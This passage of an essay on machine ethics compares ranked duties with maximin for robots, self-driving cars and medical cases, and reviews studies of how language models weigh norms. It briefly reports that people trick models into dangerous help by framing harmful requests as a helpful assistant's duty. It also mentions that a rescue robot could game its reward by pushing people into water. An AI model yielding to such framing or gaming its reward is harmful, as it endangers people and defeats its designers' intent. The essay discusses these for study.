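For comparison, Dargasz trained a second robot by a method from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. It has a single network and maximises a weighted sum of rewards for delivering, rescuing and not pushing. The moral rewards get the smallest weight that makes them always take priority over delivery. From the usual starting point, a weight of 0.53 was enough. Covering all possible positions required 3.56, because a robot one step from its delivery point must still turn back for someone in the water. Dargasz then tested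 each robot in 1,000 runs.

| Result | Ranked reasons | Weighted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Runs with a successful rescue | 631 | 874 |
| Runs in which the robot pushed someone off | 44 | 0 |
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The robot with ranked reasons detected a conflict in 44 runs, and it pushed someone in all of those runs and in no others. The other robot had learned that if it waited one step, the bystander moved on and there was still time for the rescue. It had also learned to go where people fall in and wait there.

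On these figures the weighted robot was plainly better. Dargasz objects that it had only learned the quirks of one simulation, including a drowning time that nobody would know in reality. To test how well the robots adapt, she used a version with two bridges and moved the spot where people fall in. The weighted robot then rescued someone in only 61 of 791 runs. The robot with ranked reasons also did badly, with rescues in 99 of 396 runs, because its rescue network kept steering it to the old spot. But it was easier to repair, since only that network needed retraining, while the weighted robot needed a new weight and complete retraining. This advantage comes more from having separate networks than from ranking reasons.

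The ranking itself matters more when the outcome is uncertain. In another test, every run began with a conflict. A collision had a 50% chance of pushing the bystander into the water, and Dargasz varied the per-step chance that the person already in the water would drown.

| Chance of drowning per step | Successful rescues in 1,000 runs | Bystanders pushed in |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 761 | 456 |
| 11% | 719 | 458 |
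| 30% | 413 | 450 |

The robot put the rescue first throughout. Dargasz counts this as moral robustness, because a rise from 10% to 11% should not change which duty takes priority, whereas a robot that maximises reward might switch at an arbitrary point that nobody chose. The argument is convincing for a small rise but not for a large one. At 30%, the robot pushed in more bystanders than it completed rescues, and it would have kept doing so even if rescue had been nearly hopeless. Dargasz accepts that critics could call such strictness fanatical.

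Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) offers a solution by letting some default rules determine the priority of others. Dargasz sketches how the robot could use this. If the robot can avoid pushing anyone and still have a good enough chance of completing the rescue, not pushing takes priority. Otherwise, the rescue does. This approach still depends on a number, because "good enough" requires a threshold, and Dargasz wants the judge rather than the programmer to be responsible for it.

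This condition has an odd effect. Suppose the rescue takes three steps, or four if the robot waits for the bystander, and the threshold is a 50% chance of success.

| Chance of drowning per step | Success if it goes at once | Success if it waits | Duty ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 66% | Not pushing |
| 30% | 34% | 24% | Rescue |
| 60% | 6% | 3% | Rescue |

In the last row, the robot endangers the bystander to improve the chance of rescue by less than 4 points, although in the first row it would not do so for a gain of 7 points. A better rule would compare the two chances with each other instead of comparing one with a fixed threshold.

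Ranking reasons also does not settle what counts as fulfilling them. The robot learns that from its rewards, which Dargasz had to design carefully. A reward for each person rescued could have taught the robot to push people into the water in order to rescue them, so she rewarded it only when nobody was left in the water. The judge required the robot to stay off the bridge whenever someone was on it, but the robot had learned only to avoid collisions. The judge could therefore correct the robot even when both ranked the reasons the same way.

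### Two lesser reasons against a greater one

A priority order has trouble when several weak reasons support the same action. Nair (2021), in *"Adding Up" Reasons*, imagines a cinema and a restaurant on the far side of a bridge with a $25 toll. Neither the film nor the dinner is worth the toll alone, but the two together are. Weights handle this case easily. If the film is worth $15 and the dinner $18, the total of $33 exceeds the toll. In a simple priority order, the toll ranks above the film and above the dinner, so it defeats each of them separately and you stay at home, however many such attractions are added.

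The same thing can happen with duties. A robot that ranks a promise to one patient above another patient's comfort would keep even a trivial promise when breaking it would comfort a whole ward. Ross's theory avoids this result. The bridge robot is even less sensitive to numbers. It registers only whether anyone is on the bridge, so three bystanders count the same as one. Maximin ignores numbers for a different reason, but a robot following either approach could sacrifice several people for one.

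One remedy is to add a rule for the combination, such as "there is a film and a restaurant → cross", and rank it above the toll. Prakken (2019), in *Modelling Accrual of Arguments in ASPIC+*, distinguishes writing combined reasons into rules by hand from letting the logic combine them. Handwritten rules are practical when there are only a few reasons, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five reasons on the same side have 26 combinations of two or more, and ten have 1,013.

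Simply adding up weights isn't right either. If the film and the only dinner sitting are at the same time, having both available is no better than having one. Nair collects other examples. Heat and rain may each be a reason not to go jogging, but a runner may find warm rain pleasant. In Horty's example, two symptoms each suggest a different disease that a certain drug treats, but together they suggest a third disease for which the drug is wrong. If a treatment will prolong a patient's life by at least two years, it will also prolong it by at least one, so counting both facts as reasons counts the first year twice.

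A medical robot that added a fixed weight for each symptom would give the drug most confidently to the patient who shouldn't have it, while a rule for the combination of symptoms handles that case well. So ranked rules are better when reasons interact, and weights are better when reasons add up, as the reasons for saving each life presumably do. Nair thinks methods from probability and decision theory can explain when reasons add up, but for people who take reasons as basic, this requires assuming that the strength of a reason can be expressed as a number, which Horty's ordering avoids.

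### Surface patterns in language models

Language models raise the other difficulty, whether a machine has learned the right reasons at all. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested whether models shown a person's choices pick up the value behind them or only a surface feature. They used six of Ross's duties, leaving out gratitude, and five social values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security and tradition. The surface features were 20 pairs of opposites that people rated as shallow, such as formal and informal forms of address.

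In each test, the model first reads 5, 20 or 40 choices in which a value and a surface feature always go together. For example, a user might repeatedly prefer software that avoids harming people and adapts to its users over software that corrects its past errors and never changes its behaviour. The pairs are then swapped, and the model has to predict whether the user will choose unchanging software that avoids harm or adaptable software that corrects its errors. If it expects the user to care about avoiding harm, it predicts the first. If it has only picked up the preference for adaptable software, it predicts the second.

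Over 12,000 such questions, nine widely used models followed the value only 30% of the time on average. All nine scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and the larger models did slightly worse than the smaller ones. Since the examples fit both explanations equally well, a model that follows the surface feature has not made a logical mistake. But the researchers also removed the ambiguity by explicitly telling the models to go by the underlying value. Scores rose but stayed below 50%, which is much more worrying.

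These models date from 2025, and later ones may well do better. The benchmark also measures how a model predicts someone else's choice, not which duty it would put first itself. It is most relevant to teaching machines by example. If an ethicist only marks the right answer in each case, a model may learn an irrelevant feature that the cases happen to share. This is less of a risk for GenEth and the bridge robot, because the people or programs correcting them have to give the reason as well as the answer.

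### Whether language models deliberate

Companies want language models to be helpful, honest and harmless, norms that Ashkinaze and colleagues compare to Ross's beneficence, fidelity and non-maleficence. Usually, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, the philosopher Raphaël Millière argues that this produces only shallow dispositions to respond well to certain prompts, not a general ability to notice that two norms conflict and work out which is stronger in the circumstances.

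His main evidence is that people can trick models into giving dangerous help by setting one norm against another, for example by presenting a harmful request as something a helpful assistant ought to answer. He argues that humans generally resist such tricks better because they can override their first reaction and think about which norm matters in the situation and how much. He adds that models trained to reason before answering are still vulnerable and may have new weaknesses.

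Ross's own theory suggests a reply, since he left the final judgement to a trained sense of what matters, which is itself a kind of disposition. If a model reliably gave each duty its proper weight in new situations, it would be odd to object that it had no separate faculty for deliberating. Tricking a model does not show that it lacks the ability to weigh duties, since people can be conned too, and Millière claims only that people are more resilient.

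The reply is effective against the claim that models cannot weigh duties at all. It is less useful to a designer, who needs the disposition to depend on the right features. If the disposition depends on how someone words a request, whoever describes the situation to the robot can influence which duty takes priority.

### Rewarding good arguments about duty

Practice might help models that deliberate badly. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, on conflicts of duty from four classic works of literature. A larger model extracted each dilemma and translated it into logic as a premise and two duties. A solver program then checked whether the character could fulfil either duty but not both, which is essentially how the bridge robot detects a conflict. Of the 185 candidate dilemmas, 156 passed.

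The model wrote arguments about each dilemma from five assigned standpoints, including Kant's ethics and utilitarianism. It wrote eight answers each time, compared them in pairs and received a reward for the ones it rated as better argued. The researchers then tested it on other moral questions.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
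| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party is narrating | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Identifies the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive, but its judgment did not improve. It used "must" and "should" more often and words like "because" and "though" less often. Putting four well-chosen examples in the prompt, without training, cut the changes of verdict further, to 2.1%, but raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0%.

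The solver guarantees only that the two duties conflict as the larger model encoded them. It cannot detect a bad translation or determine which duty is weightier. The reward didn't depend on which duty was weightier either, since a well-argued case for the weaker one could win. So the study is good evidence that a small model can argue well without judging well, but it didn't test what would happen if the model were rewarded for reaching the right verdict. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also cite work in which training models to reason from written principles improved their safety, which gives some hope that Millière's problem is not permanent.

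### Contradictions within one theory

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested whether three fairly small open models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B) could apply a single moral theory consistently. Each model had to answer as a deontologist (who judges acts by moral rules), a utilitarian or a virtue ethicist, in scenarios that set truth against consequences, fairness against efficiency, or emotion against cold reasoning.

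For each scenario and theory, a model answered three versions of the question. AI agents and human annotators translated the answers into formal logic, and the researchers checked each pair of answers for contradictions. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario.

The upper figure is alarming, but it is a maximum and comes from models much weaker than the best of 2026. The versions of a question also differed slightly in the moral tension they brought out, so some of the differences between answers may have been justified. Because each model had to keep to one theory, the study didn't test how models weigh several duties against each other.

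Applying the same method to Ross's theory would take extra care. "She ought to tell the truth" and "she ought to spare his feelings by lying" are compatible if both describe prima facie duties, but contradictory if both are final verdicts. A translator who wrote both kinds of "ought" the same way would find contradictions in a coherent answer. The test would have to compare only final verdicts, and only between cases with the same morally relevant facts.

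A designer could also have a language model identify the facts that trigger each duty and use a ranked list of rules to settle conflicts between them. People could then inspect and correct the ranking, which is hard to do inside a language model. The bridge robot received its facts directly from the simulator, with no chance of error, but a language model would have to recognise from a camera image or a patient's words that someone is in danger. If it accepted a misleading description, the rules would rank the wrong reasons.

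## The same dilemmas decided by both approaches

Researchers have mostly applied maximin to collisions and learned duties to cases involving patients, which are the problems that suit each approach best. Applying both to the same problems makes it easier to see what each leaves out. The rules and some of the numbers below come from Leben and the Andersons, but the calculations are new.

### The patient who refuses an antibiotic

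In MedEthEx's first training case, a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-held religious beliefs. The learned principle is to accept his refusal.

To apply maximin, suppose he has a 95% chance of survival with the drug and a 10% chance without it, and that another attempt to persuade him has a 30% chance of success.

| Action | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | 0.10 |
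| Try again to persuade him | 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.355 |
| Treat him by force | 0.95 |

Only the patient is affected, so maximin picks the action with the highest payoff for him. If only health counts, that action is forcing him to take the drug. MedEthEx avoids this because its designers did not include force among the options.

Leben avoids it by letting consent change the payoffs. Once the patient says he would rather die than break the rules of his religion, going without the drug becomes his best outcome, and the robot accepts his refusal. In a similar case Leben discusses, a patient refuses a blood transfusion for religious reasons and then loses consciousness. A doctor could secretly give her the transfusion and let her think that prayer had saved her. Leben rejects this because she prefers her religion to her health, and he sees no objective grounds for criticising that preference.

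The two approaches now agree about the antibiotic, but they disagree again on MedEthEx's other training cases. In the table, the robot can only accept the refusal or try again.

| Patient's reason for refusing | Ethicists | Maximin without consent | Leben's rule for medical robots | Leben's general consent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion (antibiotic) | Accept | Try again | Accept | Accept |
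| False rumours (relief from a virus) | Accept | Try again | Accept | Accept |
| Denial (chemotherapy) | Try again | Try again | Accept | Try again |
| Depression (facial surgery) | Try again | Try again | Accept | Try again |

If consent is ignored, maximin matches the ethicists in the last two cases. Leben's rule for medical robots, which respects any explicit refusal, matches them in the first two. His general test does best, because it requires the patient to understand more and think more clearly when he has more to lose. The man who believes the rumours is misinformed but risks little, so a low standard is enough for him. The man who denies having cancer would fail a strict one. Leben would therefore agree more closely with the ethicists if he used his general test in medicine too, provided that the robot responded to a failed test with more persuasion and not with forced treatment.

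### The collision

In the collision case, maximin requires the car to brake, because braking leaves each of four pedestrians a 0.05 chance of survival, while swerving would leave the passenger only a 0.01 chance. MedEthEx's duties don't favour either manoeuvre. Both will probably cause severe harm, so both score -2 for non-maleficence, and neither beneficence nor autonomy gives a reason to choose one over the other.

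The scale could break this tie if it took account of numbers, as Anderson and colleagues intended, but they gave no formula. Here are three possibilities.

| Scale for non-maleficence | Braking | Swerving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any likely death scores -2 | -2 | -2 | Tie |
| One likely death scores -1, several score -2 | -2 | -1 | Swerve |
| Each expected death costs one point | -3.81 | -1.03 | Swerve |

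The second scale conflicts with MedEthEx's, on which a single patient's death scores -2. The third drops the scale's limits and turns the duty into one of minimising expected deaths, as a utilitarian might. Whoever chooses the scale therefore settles most of the moral question before the car encounters anyone.

One advantage of a coarse scale is that it can keep small differences in the estimates from changing the decision. Swapping the two lowest chances of survival makes maximin switch from braking to swerving, but the result stays the same on all three duty scales. Those two chances differ by four percentage points, which may be smaller than the error in the estimates.

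Duties can also depend on the relation between the car and its passenger. If the manufacturer has promised buyers that its cars will protect them, swerving violates a duty of fidelity, and an ethicist would have to judge whether that duty outweighs the additional deaths. The promise makes no difference under maximin because it doesn't change anyone's chance of survival.

### The promised delivery

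A promise matters more when less is at stake. Suppose a robot has promised to deliver something to A but could instead help B, who is worse off.

| Action | A | B | Lowest payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Break it | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Under maximin, the robot breaks the promise because the worst-off person then has 5 rather than 4. Fidelity favours keeping the promise, and so does beneficence, since keeping it produces the larger total benefit. If a promised benefit counts n times as much as an ordinary one, as Ross suggested, the robot compares A's loss of 3n with B's gain of 1. Any n above 1 is more than enough to favour keeping the promise.

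The two approaches agree again if B's need is much greater. Suppose B gets 1 if the robot keeps its promise and 9 if it breaks it, while A's payoffs stay the same. When n is 2, A's loss counts as 6 and B's gain as 8, so the robot should break the promise on Ross's view as well as under maximin.

Leben's version of maximin compares changes from each person's prior state, so its result in the original case depends on A's and B's starting points.

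| Prior state of A and B | Changes if the robot keeps the promise | Changes if it breaks it | Leximin's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | +3, -1 | 0, 0 | Break |
| 4 and 4 | +4, 0 | +1, +1 | Break |
| 5 and 4 | +3, 0 | 0, +1 | Keep |
| 8 and 4 | 0, 0 | -3, +1 | Keep |

In the last row, the promised delivery counts as something A already has. This would give promises real force under maximin, but a designer could justify that starting point only by assuming a duty to keep promises, which is Ross's duty of fidelity.

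Leben can also account for some promises another way. He classes deception and cheating as harms because they deprive people of opportunities. If A turned down another delivery because of the robot's promise, breaking it might leave A with 3 instead of 5, and maximin would then require the robot to keep it. But this works only when someone relies on the promise. In Ross's case of the secret promise to a dying man, breaking the promise deprives no one of anything they were counting on.

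### Leximin applied to duties

The two approaches can also be combined by applying leximin to duties instead of people. The robot would choose the action whose lowest duty value is highest, breaking ties by the next-lowest value. In Leben's book, a robot that doesn't know which of a person's goods matters most to her avoids the largest loss in any of them. Similarly, a robot unsure how its duties compare might avoid the gravest violation of any duty.

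Here is how the hybrid does on the four training cases, with each action's duty values sorted from lowest to highest.

| Case | Try again | Accept | Hybrid | Ethicists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Antibiotic | -1, 2, 2 | -2, -2, 2 | Try again | Accept |
| 2. Virus | -1, 0, 1 | -1, 0, 1 | Tie | Accept |
| 3. Chemotherapy | -1, 1, 1 | -1, -1, 1 | Try again | Try again |
| 4. Facial surgery | -1, 0, 2 | -2, 0, 1 | Try again | Try again |

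Across the 18 possible cases of the dilemma, the hybrid agrees with MedEthEx in 10, ties in 2 and contradicts it in 6. All six contradictions involve fully autonomous refusals and result from the autonomy scale. Trying again scores -1 for autonomy whether or not the refusal is fully autonomous. Only the score for accepting differs, and it is 2 for a fully autonomous refusal and 1 otherwise. Leximin compares the lowest values first and usually produces a decision before reaching the score for accepting.

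If trying again after a fully autonomous refusal scores -3 instead, the hybrid agrees with MedEthEx in 16 cases and ties in the other 2. Changing the values for "some harm" from ±1 to ±1.5 and for "some improvement" from ±1 to ±0.5 breaks both ties correctly. The hybrid then matches MedEthEx in all 18 cases, but only because its scale was chosen to fit them.

Unlike MedEthEx, the hybrid also needs a common scale for the duties. To apply leximin, the designer must be able to say that a -2 for beneficence is worse than a -1 for autonomy. MedEthEx's clauses compare harm only with harm and autonomy only with autonomy. A designer who uses the hybrid because she can't compare duties will therefore still have to compare them.

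Rawls's argument for maximin doesn't apply to duties either. It relies on the fact that anyone behind the veil of ignorance might turn out to be the person with the lowest payoff, but a neglected duty isn't a position anyone could end up in. Without that argument, it is hard to see why a robot should violate three duties moderately to avoid violating one slightly more.

The hybrid is better than MedEthEx's clauses in one respect, because comparing sorted lists always produces a consistent ranking, however many actions there are. The clauses sometimes make each of two actions preferable to the other, and a care robot that has to sort its possible actions needs a consistent ranking. The hybrid also gets Ross's example of the promise and the accident right. With the values used earlier, the lowest value is -1 for helping the victims and -2 for meeting the friend, so the hybrid selects helping.

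### Maximin as one duty among several

A more modest combination still uses maximin to compare people, but only within a single duty. Ross understood justice, which seems the natural choice for that duty, as happiness in proportion to merit. Anderson and colleagues describe it as treating people as they deserve, given their past behaviour and their rights. Neither definition gives special weight to being badly off, so a designer would have to redefine justice or add a separate duty to give priority to the worst-off.

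The strength of such a duty could depend on how much an action raises the lowest payoff. In the collision, it would favour braking, but only by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A duty of non-maleficence measured in deaths would easily outweigh that. In the delivery case, the new duty would favour breaking the promise by 1 point, but fidelity and the larger total would both favour keeping it, so the robot probably would. If B's payoff would otherwise fall to 1, the new duty would be four times as strong and might well prevail.

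The duty should apply only where people's interests compete. The patient who refuses the antibiotic is the only person involved, so applying the duty to his case would count his illness twice, once as a harm and once as a loss to the worst-off person.

This arrangement meets the objection that maximin lets a tiny difference outweigh many lives. It also gives up the guarantee Rawls wanted for the worst-off, as do the planners that give maximin a weight, but here a learned clause could set a threshold. For example, priority for the worst-off might override a promise only when it would spare someone a severe loss.

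Learning such a clause requires cases on which ethicists agree. Anderson and colleagues hoped to add justice to MedEthEx and thought that bioethicists might agree about it even if ethicists in other fields did not, but there is reason to doubt this. Leben cites the bioethicists Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel, who reviewed principles for rationing and rescue, including lotteries, treating the sickest first and saving the most lives. The three would give scarce vaccines to the young and healthy before the old and sick, whereas American policy in the 2009 flu epidemic gave priority to especially vulnerable groups, including people with certain health conditions.

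Agreement may be easier to find in ordinary driving. Dietrich and Weisswange (2019), in *Distributive Justice as an Ethical Principle for Autonomous Vehicle Behavior*, extend questions of fair distribution beyond hazardous situations. Suppose a driver trying to join a busy road will wait 60 seconds if a self-driving car goes first and 20 seconds if it lets her in. Letting her in delays the car and the 19 vehicles behind it by 3 seconds each. The total delay is then 20 seconds greater, but many people would think it fair, and no one loses much if they are wrong.

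### Several theories in one car

In the Karel Čapek Center for Values in Science and Technology's *Autonomous Vehicle Ethics* (2019), a conference programme with abstracts, the philosopher Saul Smilansky argues that self-driving cars needn't imitate human moral decisions. They will be able to consider more factors than people can, evaluate them faster and exchange information with other vehicles as they drive. He therefore proposes exploring how an individual car could apply normative pluralism, the view that there is more than one sound moral principle or outlook, and perhaps relativism. His chapter *Autonomous Vehicles and Normative Pluralism* (2022) appeared in an Oxford University Press book on the ethics of such vehicles.

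One simple way for a car to use several ethical theories is to count each theory's choice as a vote. The results below include utilitarianism as a third theory.

| Dilemma | Maximin | Duties | Greatest total | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic, counting only health | Try again | Accept | Try again | Try again |
| Collision | Brake | Tie | Swerve | None |
| Promised delivery | Break | Keep | Keep | Keep |

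The vote favours keeping the promise, but it overrules the religious patient and gives no answer in the car case. If consent changed maximin's payoffs, the vote would be two to one in the patient's favour. A vote also ignores how strongly each theory favours its choice, and a designer could change the result by adding a second version of utilitarianism. Ross's kind of pluralism avoids these problems because it weighs stronger and weaker reasons within one theory.

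Leben objects to mixing principles at all. He compares a robot built from a "sampler platter" of moral intuitions to the democratic man in Plato's *Republic*, whose competing desires pull him in every direction because he has no general rule to govern them. The objection is reasonable against a car that switches theories from one decision to the next, but weaker against a robot with several duties and a fixed principle for settling conflicts between them, since that principle serves as the general rule. Still, MedEthEx's contradictory clauses give Leben some support.

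The legal scholar Giuseppe Contissa would leave the choice to passengers. His abstract for the Karel Čapek Center for Values in Science and Technology describes an "Ethical Knob" that lets them select the moral approach their car will take in an unavoidable accident. In the collision case, a pedestrian's life would then depend on a setting the passenger had chosen.

Pluralism could instead mean using different principles for different decisions. University of Twente's *UT philosophers Adam Henschke and Chirag Arora publish new article* summarises the two philosophers' case for recognising diverse values in designing autonomous vehicle systems. At the Prague conference, Nicholas Evans argued for applying Rawls's theory to future transport networks, because mobility matters to people's basic liberties and the difference principle covers how a society distributes economic and social goods. A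 city could, for example, use the difference principle to decide which neighbourhoods get self-driving buses, while each bus followed a set of duties on the road. This would bring the use of Rawls's principle much closer to the institutions he designed it for.

### What designers have to supply

The two approaches also require different information.

| | Maximin | Learned duties |
|---|---|---|
| For each action | A payoff for every person affected | A value for every duty |
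| Comparisons needed | Between people | Within each duty |
| Judged cases | None | Enough to learn a principle, with agreed answers |
| Promises and past conduct | Only if they change a payoff or its baseline | A duty of their own |

In the collision, maximin needs ten payoffs, one for each of five people under each of two actions. With forty pedestrians it would need 82, although the car could use one estimate for people in the same position. An approach with three duties needs six values in either case, one for each duty under each action, but someone must decide how those values reflect the number of people. In the patient's case, maximin needs two payoffs, while MedEthEx needs six duty values and a principle learned from four earlier cases.

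Leben lets a car use average values when it can't determine someone's age or size. Rebecca Davnall, another speaker at the Karel Čapek Center for Values in Science and Technology's conference, argues that cars should collect very little of this information. Age is hard to judge by appearance, and the complex data needed to train cars to use such details may contain hidden human biases. She would have cars make an emergency stop in their own lane, because swerving lengthens the stopping distance and can cause a spin. In the collision case, a car following her rule would brake, as maximin recommends, but it would still brake if the two lowest chances of survival were reversed and maximin no longer recommended braking.

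Assigning values to duties requires less precise measurement than maximin but more interpretation. Anderson and colleagues chose medicine partly because health workers usually have the information to judge which duties are involved and how strongly. A self-driving car can't ask anyone for that information, and a care robot may have only what the patient says.

Designers also correct mistakes differently in the two approaches. If engineers doubt a survival estimate used in maximin, they can check it against crash records. Those records can't settle whether a refusal deserves a 1 or a 2 for the duty of autonomy, so designers need an ethicist's judgement. If ethicists reject a duty principle's verdict, they can enter the case and have the program revise the principle. A designer who accepts every payoff in the collision but still thinks the car should swerve has to change maximin itself.
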